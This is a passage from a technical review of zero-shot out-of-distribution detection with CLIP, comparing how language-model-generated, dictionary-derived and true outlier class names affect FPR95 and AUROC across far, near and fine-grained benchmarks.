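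The raw list makes CLIPN worse, raising its average FPR95 on the four far sets from 31.1% to 35.6%. Ding and Pang blame synonyms of the known names, which an exact match misses, and the length of the list, which takes too much of the total away from the known names. Their method, Outlier Label Exposure, therefore cleans the list in three steps:

1. It sorts the text vectors of the nouns into 500 clusters and replaces each cluster with its average.
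2. It keeps the 50 averages that are farthest from the known names.
3. It picks 150 known names from the edges of the known list and blends each with the nearest of the 50 averages. The outlier side makes up at least half of each blend.

Clustering alone gives an FPR95 of 31.5%, and filtering the raw names alone gives 32.7%, so neither beats plain CLIPN. Using both lowers it to 26.5%, and adding the blends lowers it further to 24.1%. Names from ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes, do almost as well, at 25.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with EOE's because CLIPN is a much stronger baseline than plain CLIP.

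The blends use arithmetic in place of a language model. EOE prompts one for things that lie between the known classes and the rest of the world, such as a zebra when the list includes a horse. A blend is a point in that same region, although it may not correspond to any real thing.

### What a language model could still add

A dictionary has practical advantages. The same words and CLIP model always produce the same list, while EOE's published results are averages over three different lists. NegLabel also doesn't depend on a language model, which might refuse to generate a long list or might later change. Selecting the words takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and comparing a picture with all 10,000 words takes about a millisecond.

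The best argument for generation is that NegLabel's rule discards the words most like the known names, and these are often the names of the hardest outliers. A language model can be told to supply look-alikes. Cao and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing only the instruction to GPT-3.5, on three hard pairs of known classes and outliers. Average FPR95 was 56.4% when they asked for look-alikes, 58.0% for dissimilar things and 60.6% for unrelated ones. MCM, which uses no extra names, had 60.2%. With EOE's score and a few hundred names, unrelated names gave no improvement over MCM, so the whole gain depended on what the model wrote.

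This is consistent with NegLabel's success with words like "isthmus", because NegLabel uses thousands of words and a temperature of 0.01, so many slight matches can add up. EOE's score relies more on the single best generated name, which has to be a good match. A sceptic can fairly say that generated names are unnecessary for far outliers if the system can use a large, suitable dictionary. The claim is less convincing for near outliers, where names of look-alikes of selected classes did better than dictionary words in the ANTS experiments.

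A language model can also adapt to the task. Given a list of car models, it can suggest others, while a general dictionary contains few car models and doesn't mark them as relevant. The two approaches can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues apply a distance rule like NegLabel's to names that a language model has written, and NegRefine uses a language model to remove unsuitable words from a dictionary list.

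## How much is gained on far, near and fine-grained outliers

The benchmark results only partly fit the идea that a language model's names help most with near and fine-grained outliers, as they should if its main advantage is naming look-alikes. Cao and colleagues tested EOE on all three grades of outlier with the same image model (CLIP-B/16), the same penalty and lists from GPT-3.5, so their results are the easiest to compare across grades. The figures are average FPR95 in percent.

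| Outliers | Known list | MCM | EOE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Birds, cars, foods, pets | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Far | ImageNet-1K | 42.8 | 30.1 | 12.7 |
| Near | ImageNet-10, ImageNet-20 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| Near | ImageNet-1K | 84.1 | 79.8 | 4.3 |
| Fine-grained | Half of the birds, cars, foods, pets | 68.7 | 60.5 | 8.2 |

The names helped in every row, with the largest gain on far outliers. The gains in the first and third rows are small partly because there was little left to improve, and simpler scores achieve most of the first gain without any extra names. There was much more to improve on near outliers with ImageNet-1K as the known list, but the names removed only four of 84 points. The length of the known list seems to matter as much as whether the outliers are far, near or fine-grained, since MCM accepts many more far outliers with a thousand known classes than near outliers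 with ten or twenty.

### Far outliers and a list of scenery

For ImageNet-1K, results differ greatly between the four far sets, which the average does not show. The table shows EOE with 300 names, the length of the list that Cao and colleagues print, and with 500 names, the number used in their main results.

| Outliers | MCM | EOE, 300 names | EOE, 500 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 30.92 | 20.19 | 12.29 |
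| SUN (mostly natural scenes) | 37.59 | 22.64 | 20.40 |
| Places (indoor, urban, natural) | 44.71 | 31.77 | 30.16 |
| Textures (surfaces, patterns) | 57.85 | 57.19 | 57.53 |

SUN, Places and iNaturalist each contribute 10,000 pictures, so on iNaturalist the 500 names cut the number of wrongly accepted plants from about 3,100 to 1,200. On Textures the names made almost no difference, and AUROC fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.6%. EOE's overall average beats those of the compared methods that train on labelled ImageNet pictures, the best of which wrongly accepts 35.9% of outliers on average. That method does better than EOE on Textures, though, where it wrongly accepts 51.2%.

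The likely explanation is that the printed list includes scenery but no interiors and almost no patterns. With 300 names, EOE removed 40% of MCM's errors on SUN, 35% on iNaturalist, 29% on Places and 1% on Textures, roughly the order one would predict from the names. However, the idea that the list suits three of the four sets is an inference that Cao and colleagues did not test. Their results also average three lists, of which they print only one.

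Their experiments with other image-text models support the inference. They repeated the far test with six other versions of CLIP and with GroupViT, AltCLIP and ALIGN, three models from other groups. With all nine, EOE lowered FPR95 by at least 10 points on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. On Textures, the results ranged from 2.3 points better to 1.9 points worse. The names depend only on the known classes, so all nine models presumably received the same lists, and EOE helped least on Textures with every model.

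The choice of names probably matters more than any inherent difficulty with textures, since CLIP rejects textures much better when it has their true names. GPT-4's list also did a little better than GPT-3.5's, with 53.7% on Textures. When Cao and colleagues used CIFAR-10's ten animal and vehicle classes as the known list, generated names cut FPR95 on Textures from 16.4% to 5.6%.

The 12.7-point gain is therefore not a good forecast of what a user will see. The gain might be larger if the outliers are landscapes, or zero if they are upholstery samples.

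### House numbers and damaged photographs

Generated names can also make detection worse in the CIFAR-10 experiment. When the outliers are photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, FPR95 rises from 3.98% with MCM to 5.78% with EOE. With CIFAR-100 as the known list, it rises from 64.5% to 68.5%. This is probably because look-alikes of animals and vehicles don't include digits, so the extra names compete with the known names for pictures of known classes but don't match the outliers.

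The loss is small beside the gains on the other outlier sets. With CIFAR-10 as the known list, FPR95 on Places falls from 36.6% to 11.9%, and the average over all four sets falls from 15.5% to 7.0%. With CIFAR-100, the average falls from 75.1% to 62.5%, but EOE still accepts 77.6% of the Places outliers. MCM accepts 98.4% of them, which is worse than guessing, while a plain threshold on the best raw similarity accepts only 65.6%.

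The extra names help more when the photographs of known classes are damaged. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression. Cao and colleagues used the mildest of its five levels for the known classes and the usual four far sets as outliers. This damage raised MCM's average FPR95 from 42.8% to between 52% and 93%, depending on the kind. EOE beat MCM by 15 to 28 points on all 19 kinds, compared with 12.7 points on clean pictures.

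EOE's own error rate also rose on poor pictures, to between 35% and 70%. With zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving towards its subject, EOE did worse than the best raw similarity alone, with an FPR95 of 69.6% compared with 62.9%. This is a bit surprising, because on clean pictures the raw similarity is much worse than either MCM or EOE.

### Near outliers in small and large lists

On the two small subsets of ImageNet, EOE prompts for three look-alikes of each known class. FPR95 fell from 5.0% to 4.2% with ImageNet-10 as the known classes, and from 17.4% to 13.9% with ImageNet-20. If the subsets use ImageNet's validation pictures, which number 50 per class, EOE rejected about 8 more outliers out of 1,000 in the first case and 17 more out of 500 in the second.

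Differences between papers are larger than that. Two other groups measured about 13% for MCM on the ImageNet-20 test, which is slightly better than EOE's result here. When Xu and colleagues reran both methods, MCM scored 9.1% and EOE 6.4%. With ImageNet-10 as the known list, EOE did worse than MCM (7.0% against 5.7%). EOE was still ahead on average, but by 0.7 points, compared with 2.1 in the original paper.

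The ImageNet-20 result also depends on a filter applied only to this list. Cao and colleagues removed generated names whose similarity to a known name exceeded 85%, because otherwise too many known pictures would match them. The filter is sensible, since ImageNet-20 contains close relatives such as "eft" and "common newt". But the paper doesn't report the result without it, and a user with a new list wouldn't know whether to apply it.

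The small subsets are too easy to reveal much about harder cases. With all thousand ImageNet classes known, both detectors accept most pictures in SSB-hard and NINCO. EOE lowered FPR95 from 88.7% to 86.0% on SSB-hard and from 79.4% to 73.6% on NINCO. A system that still accepts about three quarters of the outliers in NINCO is of little practical use as a filter, even if its scores carry some information.

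A stronger language model did not change this. On NINCO, Cao and colleagues tried lists from five models, and FPR95 stayed between 72.9% and 73.8%. GPT-4's list had a lower AUROC than GPT-3.5's (75.0% against 76.9%). The number of names may be a bigger obstacle than the quality of each one. A thousand known classes have many thousands of look-alikes, and a name that fits one outlier may also fit a known class.

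*ANTS* attributes EOE's poor results in its comparison to this second problem. EOE's FPR95 there averages 82.9% on SSB-hard and NINCO, worse than MCM's 79.0%, whereas Cao and colleagues found an improvement of four points. EOE has the better AUROC even in the *ANTS* table, at 66.9% against 60.1% for MCM.

The contradiction probably has more to do with the baseline than with EOE. The table in question uses OpenOOD, a benchmark collection whose near and far sets were also used in the ANTS ablation. It lists MCM's average FPR95 on the three far sets as 68.5%. Elsewhere in the same paper, MCM's FPR95 is 32.2% on iNaturalist and 58.5% on Textures, two of those sets. Even if MCM accepted every picture in OpenImage-O, the third set, the average would be only 63.6%. The two tables must therefore use different versions of MCM or of the pictures, so the OpenOOD figures can't safely be used to measure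 a gain over MCM.

### Fine-grained outliers

EOE uses 500 generated names for each of the four split collections. For comparison, the table also includes MaxLogit (the highest raw similarity), CLIPN (which has a trained "no" encoder), and EOE with the prompt meant for far outliers.

| Collection | MCM | MaxLogit | CLIPN | EOE | EOE, far prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83.6 | 76.9 | 73.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
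| Cars | 84.0 | 72.2 | 53.3 | 76.8 | 76.2 |
| Foods | 43.4 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 38.0 | 40.0 |
| Pets | 63.9 | 65.7 | 53.9 | 52.6 | 67.3 |
| Average | 68.7 | 64.1 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 65.3 |

EOE beat MCM on all four collections, by 5 to 11 points and by an average of 8.20. The paper's text gives this average as 3.59 points, which is actually the gain over MaxLogit. Switching the score from MCM to MaxLogit, without adding any names, provides more than half of the 8.20-point gain.

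Generated names work best on pets, where no method without them did better. The list of known breeds is short, and GPT-3.5 presumably knows most of the others. They work worst on cars, where the raw similarity beat EOE by almost five points and CLIPN beat it by more than 23. A language model can list car models, so CLIP may not connect the names of similar cars with their pictures well enough for a rival name to help. CLIPN's success suggests that the pictures contain enough information to do better.

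These results come from one random split of each collection. Meyer's repeated splits of similar collections gave standard deviations of three to five points in AUROC, so another split could plausibly reorder methods as close as EOE and MaxLogit, which both average 81.8%.

### When the kind of outlier is unknown

The last column shows EOE with the far prompt, as if the user didn't know which kind of outlier to expect. On pets, EOE's FPR95 is then 67.3%, which is worse than MCM's 63.9% and almost 15 points worse than with the right prompt. Averaged over the four collections, EOE gains 3.4 points with the far prompt and 8.2 with the right one.

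The results in that column are within about four points of MaxLogit's on each collection, which fits how EOE's score works. The far prompt leads the model to name things outside the family, and these names fit known and unknown breeds about equally badly, so they don't help distinguish one breed from another. They do stop the other known breeds from dominating the average, so the score mostly reflects the picture's similarity to its closest known name, which MaxLogit measures without a language model.

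On near outliers, using the far prompt instead of the near one did surprisingly little damage. With ImageNet-10 as the known list, the far prompt gave an FPR95 of 5.5%, slightly worse than MCM's 5.0%. With ImageNet-20, it gave 11.4%, better than the near prompt's 13.9%. Averaged over the two, the far prompt gave 8.4% and the near prompt 9.1%. These sets are small, so the difference may be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that users need a separate near prompt.

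The far prompt did worse than MCM on two of the six near and fine-grained tests. On pets, its AUROC was higher than MCM's (88.2% against 84.9%), so it ranked most pictures better and failed mainly at the strict threshold that FPR95 uses. Cao and colleagues did not test the opposite mistake, such as using a prompt meant for unknown dog breeds when the outliers are landscapes.

### What pictures add to the names

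With ImageNet-1K as the known list, *ANTS* reports an FPR95 of 0.5% on iNaturalist, 5.4% on SUN, 20.2% on Places and 18.5% on Textures, for an average of 11.2%. Compared with EOE, the error falls by 10 to 15 points on the first three sets and by 39 points on Textures, where a model with access to the images doesn't have to generate the names of fabrics in advance.

The descriptions account for only part of this gain, because ANTS starts with Jiang and colleagues' dictionary words, which on their own give an FPR95 of 43.6% on Textures. AdaNeg, which learns from the suspects without describing them, lowers that to 31.3%. ANTS still accepts most near outliers, with an FPR95 of 61.0%.

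The results for MM-OOD, which gives the language model pictures other than the test images, are less clear. On the two small near tests, Xu and colleagues report 3.8% with ImageNet-10 as the known list and 5.2% with ImageNet-20. Both results are better than those of MCM and EOE in the same experiment, but neither of those methods uses pictures of the known classes.

On far outliers, with 12 names per known class, MM-OOD beat EOE only on foods, where it halved FPR95 from 2.2% to 1.1%. It matched EOE on cars and was about 0.1 percentage points worse on birds and pets. With only four names per class, it did slightly better than EOE on all four datasets, so the drawings may help more when the list is short.

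MM-OOD's results on far outliers for ImageNet-1K are hard to use, because its error is well above what MCM usually gets without generated names. Most of the gap comes from iNaturalist, where both MM-OOD and the rerun of EOE accept about 70% of the outliers. On Textures they accept about 54%, a little better than MCM's usual result.

Xu and colleagues may have used different iNaturalist pictures. The usual test set contains only plants, but they describe theirs as a collection of more than 8,000 species. If it includes animals, many of its "outliers" belong to classes on the ImageNet list or close to them. Their bird results fit this explanation. With 200 bird species as the known list, about 15% of the iNaturalist pictures are accepted as known whether the score uses EOE's names, MM-OOD's names or none, whereas Cao and colleagues report less than half a percent for both EOE and MaxLogit.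 We would expect a similar share to be accepted under every score if some of the outliers were birds. This is a guess from the numbers, but until somebody checks it, MM-OOD's ImageNet-1K results are only comparable with the EOE rerun beside them, which averages 59.1% against MM-OOD's 58.3%.

### The best figures of 2026

The next table compares these results with those of newer methods, all with ImageNet-1K as the known classes and CLIP-B/16 as the image model. One is CSP, a 2024 extension of Jiang and colleagues' dictionary method that adds modified names of broad categories. Another is InterNeg, which *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* introduced in 2026. InterNeg selects dictionary words by comparing them with images of the known classes, then turns suspected outliers into additional text vectors during testing. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

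| Method | Learns from the test stream | Four far sets | OpenOOD near | OpenOOD far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOE | No | 30.1 | 82.9 | 46.7 |
| Dictionary words (Jiang and colleagues) | No | 25.4 | 68.2 | 27.3 |
| CSP | No | 17.5 | – | – |
| AdaNeg | Yes | 18.9 | 67.5 | 17.3 |
| InterNeg | Yes | 14.0 | 65.4 | 17.0 |
| ANTS | Yes | 11.2 | 61.0 | 15.4 |

ANTS has the best results in all three columns. Outside the table, Yang and colleagues' TINS has a lower error on the four far sets (6.7%), but it uses both the stream and sample pictures of the known classes. The InterNeg paper describes its method as zero-shot, although the method uses 16 training pictures per class to choose its words.

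Among the methods that do not learn from the stream, CSP, which takes its words from a dictionary, has the best result on far outliers. Its error on the four far sets is more than 12 points lower than that of EOE, which uses a language model. On these figures, a user who must fix the list before seeing any images has little reason to prefer a language model for far outliers. EOE also does worse than dictionary words on near outliers, at least in the *ANTS* comparison.

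Most of the recent progress comes from access to the stream. In InterNeg's ablation, choosing better dictionary words lowered average FPR95 on the four far sets from 25.4% to 24.1%, and adding learning from suspected outliers in the stream lowered it to 14.0%. Learning from the stream with the original dictionary words gave 14.8%, so the stream accounts for about ten of the eleven points of improvement.

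This advantage depends on what the stream contains. *InterNeg* tests mixes ranging from 100 outliers per known picture to 1,000 known pictures per outlier, and reports that its method beats AdaNeg in all of them. This range is wider than the one in the *ANTS* experiments, but the results at the extremes rest on very few pictures. The streams in which outliers are rarest contain just ten of them, so FPR95 can change only in steps of ten points.

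On near outliers, training still gives slightly better results. LAPT, a 2024 method that tunes its prompts on additional data, has an FPR95 of 58.9% on the OpenOOD near sets, two points lower than ANTS. No method in either paper's comparison gets below 50%.

Small leads are hard to trust because papers keep reusing the same test sets. The four far sets date from 2021, and every new method has to improve results on them to look worthwhile, so some of the apparent progress is likely to be adaptation to these particular pictures. InterNeg uses the number of sample pictures and the maximum number of added vectors that gave the best results on the benchmarks themselves. ANTS is more careful in one respect: it selects 8% of the known classes in every experiment, even though this isn't the best share for every dataset. EOE keeps its penalty fixed but changes its prompt, the number of names and,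 for ImageNet-20, its filter.

Few of the results include a measure of random variation. Cao and colleagues average three lists without giving the spread, and the main tables for ANTS and InterNeg give only single values. Both papers also test Jiang and colleagues' dictionary method, which gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Its FPR95 on OpenOOD's far sets is 27.3% in the ANTS paper and 23.7% in the InterNeg paper, a difference of 3.6 points for what should be the same detector. ANTS leads InterNeg by 1.6 points on those sets, well within that difference. Its 4.5-point lead on near outliers is more convincing, because the two papers' figures for the dictionary method differ by only 1.3 points there.

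## Whether a generated name must match the true class

The methods with the lowest error rates in 2026 learn from the outliers they encounter, which suggests that rival names work better the closer they are to the actual outliers. Researchers disagree about how close they need to be. Cao and colleagues consider it impractical to expect a language model to name the true classes, because the outliers in real use are diverse and unpredictable. They think a wrong name is good enough if it fits the outlier better than the known names do. *ANTS* disagrees, arguing that the remaining distance between such names and the outliers reduces accuracy.

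The two views are partly compatible. A detector can reject an image using a generated name that is only close to the true class, but it could still reject many more images with the correct name.

### Rejection by the wrong name

In Cao and colleagues' main example, the known list is ImageNet-10, and GPT-3.5's look-alikes include "submarine", probably because a submarine resembles a container ship. "Submarine" fits pictures of steam locomotives better than any other name, known or generated, so the system rejects those pictures. With ImageNet-20 as the known list, antelopes match "giraffe" in the same way. When the team plotted the softmax shares, pictures of one unseen class tended to cluster around one wrong name, whereas MCM tended to lump all the outlier classes together.

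Esmaeilpour and colleagues give a similar example for ZOC. The picture shows a boat, and the known names are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog. The decoder doesn't produce the word "boat", but its other words fit the picture well enough for ZOC to reject the picture. This is less surprising than the locomotive example, because ZOC generates its words from the picture, and they may name other things in it, such as water.

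The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that a wrong name can work but not how often it does. GPT-3.5's names for ImageNet-10 also included "zebra", a true outlier class, so EOE's result on that list reflects both exact matches and near matches.

Cao and colleagues also tested a score that assigns the lowest possible value to a picture whose best match is a generated name, and the picture's MCM score otherwise. With ImageNet-1K as the known list and Textures as outliers, its FPR95 was 60.6%, slightly worse than MCM's 57.9%. Its FPR95 was 100% with NINCO as outliers and also on the split food collection.

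The system accepts every outlier when more than 5% of the known-class pictures match a generated name best. All of those pictures get the lowest score, so the threshold has to drop to that score.

A generated name that scores higher than the known names on outliers may still be inadequate, because it may also score higher on too many pictures of known classes. It also doesn't strictly need to score higher on outliers. Suppose a generated name scores 0.02 below the best known name for an outlier and 0.08 below it for a known picture. At a temperature of 0.01, and ignoring all other names, the known name's share is 0.88 for the outlier and 0.9997 for the known picture. A threshold of 0.95 separates the two, even though the generated name scores lower in both cases.

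A name closer to the true class helps mainly with less typical pictures. In the zebra example, the picture's similarity is 0.27 to "giraffe" and 0.26 to "horse". Another zebra photo, taken from a different angle, might have a similarity of 0.29 to "horse". If its similarity to "giraffe" is still 0.27, the share for "horse" is 0.88, and the system may well accept the picture. If the list contained "zebra", with a similarity of 0.32, the share for "horse" would be only 0.05.

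### CLIP with the outliers' true names

The most direct way to measure how much wrong names hurt detection is to supply the right ones. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) did this with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using the known names' total share as the score. They also tried rival names that require no knowledge of the outliers, made by putting "the opposite of" before each known name. The figures are AUROC in percent.

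| Known list | Outliers | No rival names | "The opposite of" known names | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 61.37 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 71.89 | 94.68 |

The two results with true names are identical because both use the same 110 names and the same pictures. Swapping the roles of the lists turns each score into one minus itself, which leaves AUROC unchanged. The two results are therefore effectively one experiment, and the gains of 25 and 5.5 points differ only because the starting points do. CIFAR-100 probably starts lower because it contains "bus", "streetcar" and "pickup truck", which fit CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks fairly well until the true names are available.

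The "opposite" names are a useful control for the number of names. With CIFAR-100 as the known list, a hundred of them lowered AUROC by eight points, while ten true names raised it by 25. CLIP probably places "the opposite of horse" close to "horse", so the phrase competes with "horse" for pictures of horses and attracts few outliers.

An AUROC of 94.7% is close to human performance on this task. The researchers reached about 96% when they tried to pick the CIFAR-10 pictures out of a mixture, knowing only the class names. Some errors are hard for anyone to avoid because the datasets overlap. CIFAR-10's "automobile" class includes many vans, which also appear under "bus" in CIFAR-100, and one CIFAR-10 "cat" is a fox.

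Overlap can't explain all the remaining error, though. A different vision model, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and then given ten example pictures of each outlier class, reached 99.5%. It had far more training for the task than CLIP, but the result shows that the pictures contain information that CLIP doesn't recover when it is given only the names.

Fort and colleagues added a single rival name, "number", to reject house numbers from SVHN. AUROC rose from 93.1% to 99.7% with CIFAR-100 as the known list, and from 96.9% to 99.95% with CIFAR-10. SVHN's ten classes are the individual digits, so a rival can evidently be much broader than the true class when nothing on the known list looks like the outliers. It still has to name the right sort of thing, since EOE's look-alikes of the CIFAR classes slightly worsened the rejection of house numbers.

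Fort and colleagues had in mind applications where someone knows the names of likely outliers but has no pictures of them. Esmaeilpour and colleagues object that this isn't practical. For judging generated names, Fort and colleagues' experiment is most useful as an estimate of what a perfect guess would achieve.

### How far generated names fall short

Cao and colleagues report results using the true class names for many of their tests. The table gives FPR95 in percent, except in the last column, which shows how far EOE closes the gap between MCM and the true names.

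| Known list | Outliers | MCM | EOE | True names | Gap closed by EOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10, ImageNet-20 | Each other | 11.20 | 9.07 | 0.20 | 19% |
| ImageNet-1K | Places | 44.71 | 30.16 | 13.24 | 46% |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 57.85 | 57.53 | 24.29 | 1% |
| Half of birds, cars, foods, pets | The other half | 68.72 | 60.52 | 40.01 | 29% |

On the two small near tests, the true names leave almost no errors, so CLIP can tell these classes apart very well when given their names. The submarine and giraffe examples also come from these tests. EOE's near misses work better than no outlier names, but they let through about 45 times as many outliers as the true names. This supports the view in *ANTS* that the remaining distance between generated and true names matters.

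Wrong names work about as well as correct ones when the known classes all belong to one narrow category and the outliers are far from it. With car models as the known classes and Places as the outliers, FPR95 is 0.06% with EOE's names and 0.07% with the true ones. With pets as the known classes, it is 0.15% and 0.08%, a difference of about seven images in 10,000. Almost any name for a building or landscape fits a street scene better than the name of a car or dog breed.

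The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of closeness, because the list of true names also contains no surplus names. For the split food collection, GPT-3.5's printed answer includes "pizza", one of the true outlier classes, and a list of 500 foods probably includes many of the others. Yet EOE's FPR95 is 38.0%, compared with 11.3% for the true names and 43.4% for MCM. The hundreds of surplus foods may compete with the known dishes and cancel much of the benefit of the correct guesses. Adding the true names to the generated list would show how much of the loss comes from missing names and how much from surplus ones.

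### When the true names are not enough

For fine-grained outliers, many errors remain even when the generated name matches the true class. The table gives FPR95 in percent and includes CLIPN, the version of CLIP with a trained "no" encoder.

| Collection | EOE | True names | CLIPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.7 | 61.2 | 73.5 |
| Cars | 76.8 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| Foods | 38.0 | 11.3 | 43.3 |
| Pets | 52.6 | 29.2 | 53.9 |

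Even with the correct name of every unseen bird species on the list, the system accepts 61% of the outliers. Better species suggestions from a language model can't fix this, because CLIP doesn't match the right species name to the picture reliably enough. In the food results, CLIP separates dishes well once it has their names, so the problem doesn't apply to all fine distinctions.

The limit seems to come more from how CLIP matches names to pictures than from the pictures themselves. On cars, CLIPN uses only the known names and still has a lower FPR95 than CLIP with the true names, though its AUROC is slightly worse (82.3% against 83.7%). The scoring rule may also play a part, since the true-name results presumably use EOE's default penalty and another setting might lower their FPR95.

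### Close to the known classes or close to the outliers

The language model hasn't seen the outliers, so EOE prompts it for classes that look like the known ones, on the assumption that these will also resemble the outliers. Cao and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing three instructions to GPT-3.5. The table breaks down the averages by pair, with FPR95 in percent and ImageNet-1K as the known list for Textures and NINCO.

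| Names requested | Textures | NINCO | Split foods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 57.85 | 79.40 | 43.38 | 60.21 |
| Unrelated | 60.69 | 79.36 | 41.89 | 60.64 |
| Visually dissimilar | 58.86 | 75.10 | 40.00 | 57.98 |
| Look-alikes | 57.55 | 73.63 | 37.95 | 56.37 |

Look-alike names did best on all three pairs, which supports the assumption behind the prompts. But names chosen to look different from the known classes beat the merely unrelated names every time, when they should have done worst if resemblance were the main factor.

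The instructions may not have changed the names much. For "horse", GPT-3.5 gave pineapple, laptop and mountain as dissimilar things, and pineapple, laptop and sunglasses as unrelated ones. The printed prompts also share a worked example that gives trumpets, helmets and rucksacks for a water jug, whether the request is for similar, dissimilar or unrelated things. These prompts are for near outliers, and those for the other tests may have differed more. Still, if requests as alike as "dissimilar" and "unrelated" can produce results 2.7 points apart, the 1.6-point difference between look-alikes and dissimilar names could easily come from the particular words generated.

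Replacing the look-alikes with the true names lowers FPR95 by 33 points on Textures and 27 on the split foods, while no change of instruction in the table moves either result by more than about four points. Names that resemble a known class are apparently a weak substitute for names that resemble the outliers.

*ANTS* explains the weakness by noting that outliers usually resemble only a few known classes. If the outliers look like burritos, the look-alikes of a thousand other classes are far from them and can only take probability away from known pictures. *ANTS* calls these names false negative labels. Its ablation fits this explanation, since look-alikes helped with near outliers only when ANTS selected the classes first.

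### Distances between names and pictures

*ANTS* also illustrates its argument with a map of CLIP's vectors for ImageNet pictures, outlier pictures from SUN and several competing sets of texts. Jiang and colleagues' dictionary words and EOE's names lie far from the outlier pictures, while the sentences that ANTS writes lie closer. The map was made with t-SNE, which reduces vectors with hundreds of dimensions to two. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together but can stretch or shrink larger gaps, so the map does not reliably measure how far the texts are from the pictures.

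The error rates are better evidence, and they suggest that using the true class name isn't always the best way to reject outliers. On Textures, ANTS accepts 18.5% of the outliers, compared with 24.3% for Cao and colleagues' system with the true names. On Places, the system with the true names does better, accepting 13.2% compared with 20.2% for ANTS. The two systems use different scores and prompts, so the comparison is loose. But a class name like "striped" describes little of a particular piece of fabric, and a sentence about a similar piece may well fit the picture more closely.

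Measuring closeness between two names raises a further problem. Jiang and colleagues' method chooses dictionary words by their distance from the known names. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* objects that CLIP's training compares pictures with texts, never two texts. The two kinds of similarity also have different scales, since a picture and its correct name typically score 0.3, while two related names can exceed 0.85.

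A word can be far from a known name such as "horse" and still match a photograph of a horse too well. If a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to "horse" and another word has a similarity of 0.9 to "horse", that word's similarity to the picture can geometrically be anything from −0.15 to 0.69, though CLIP's real vectors won't fill this whole range.

The paper shows an ImageNet picture of a triceratops that the dictionary method wrongly rejects because "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, scores higher than "triceratops". For another picture of a known class, no single word outscores the correct name, but "yellow-banded", "dwarf golden chinkapin" and many others together outweigh it.

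The InterNeg method selects dictionary words by comparing them with pictures of the known classes. For each class, it averages the vectors of sample pictures and measures how similar the class name is to that average. A word qualifies only if, for every known class, it is less similar to the average than the class name is. If "horse" has a similarity of 0.29 to the average horse picture, a word at 0.31 fails, and a word at 0.20 passes for that class with a margin of 0.09. InterNeg keeps the 2,000 qualifying words with the largest total margins.

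On the four far sets, this selection gained only about a point over words chosen by text distance. But the baseline figure matches the result Jiang and colleagues published for 10,000 words. With 2,000 words, they measured 30.4%, so the gain may be closer to six points when the lists are the same length.

The selection rule keeps words away from the known pictures but doesn't bring them closer to the outliers, so InterNeg also fits text vectors to suspected outliers. These vectors lower FPR95 to 14.0% when InterNeg filters them by their distance from known pictures, but only to 20.0% when it filters them by text distance, probably because some suspected outliers are actually pictures of known classes. A text vector fitted to a horse picture mistaken for an outlier may lie far from the word "horse", but it will be close to pictures of horses, so only comparing it with pictures reveals the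 mistake.

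## When generated names are invented, too general or secretly known

The list that GPT-3.5 wrote for ImageNet-1K contains some odd entries. "Desert oasis with camels- Lavender field" uses a stray hyphen to join two scenes that hardly belong in one picture, so it may match nothing. "Safari wildlife" covers unknown animals but also zebras and antelopes, which are ImageNet classes. The list also includes nine different beaches, which compete with the ImageNet class "beach" for its pictures.

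### Names that fit nothing real

CLIP's text encoder turns any string into a vector, whether or not the string refers to anything. If a language model makes up a bird species, the name's vector is probably among those of real birds. If no image is close to that vector, the name wastes a place on the list but barely affects the scores. In a softmax with a temperature of 0.01, a name that scores 0.15 below the best match gets less than a millionth of the best match's weight.

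A generated name does more harm if CLIP matches it to unrelated pictures. This can happen even with real words that CLIP has rarely seen. For example, the fern genus "Amauropelta" outscored "triceratops" on a picture of a triceratops. Someone reading the list couldn't tell which pictures CLIP will match to such a name.

An invented name isn't necessarily bad, though. Ding and Pang's blended vectors lowered the error rate, and they may not correspond to any real thing either. A name's usefulness depends on where its vector lies relative to the pictures, so the oasis with the lavender field may still help to reject deserts. Cao and colleagues do not count the invented names in their lists or measure how those names affect the results. The best evidence on false output comes from related work that uses language models to describe the known classes.

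### False descriptions of known classes

In *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dai, Lang and colleagues (2023) used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family, to list visual features of each known class. For a goldfish, it listed a long, flowing tail, small black eyes, a small mouth and dorsal fins. For a hen, it listed a yellow beak, but also a "featherless head" and webbed legs. CLIP then compares the picture with phrases such as "hen which has featherless head" instead of the class name alone.

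They first tried this with Menon and Vondrick's existing method, which uses all the descriptions. Classification improved, but rejection got worse. With ImageNet-1K as the known list, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.0%, while average FPR95 on the four far sets rose from 42.7% to 49.0%. Accuracy rose by three points on foods and five on pets, while FPR95 roughly doubled on both but stayed below 4%. On birds, however, FPR95 fell from 7.1% to 4.7%.

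The same descriptions can improve classification but make rejection harder, because classification only requires a picture to match its own class better than the other known classes. Rejection also requires outliers to match all the known classes poorly. Dai and colleagues found that descriptions raised the similarity of known pictures to their own classes, but also raised the outliers' highest similarity to any known class.

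The researchers blame false features, and describing a hen as bare-headed could match it to pictures of other birds. But some true features could cause the same problem. A goldfish has a small mouth, and so do thousands of other animals. Since the researchers did not count the false descriptions, it is hard to say how much of the loss comes from false features and how much from vague ones.

Their remedy keeps a description only if the model gives consistent answers:

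1. The language model describes each class several times.
2. For each answer, CLIP retrieves the 50 best-matching pictures from 50,000 unlabelled ImageNet training pictures.
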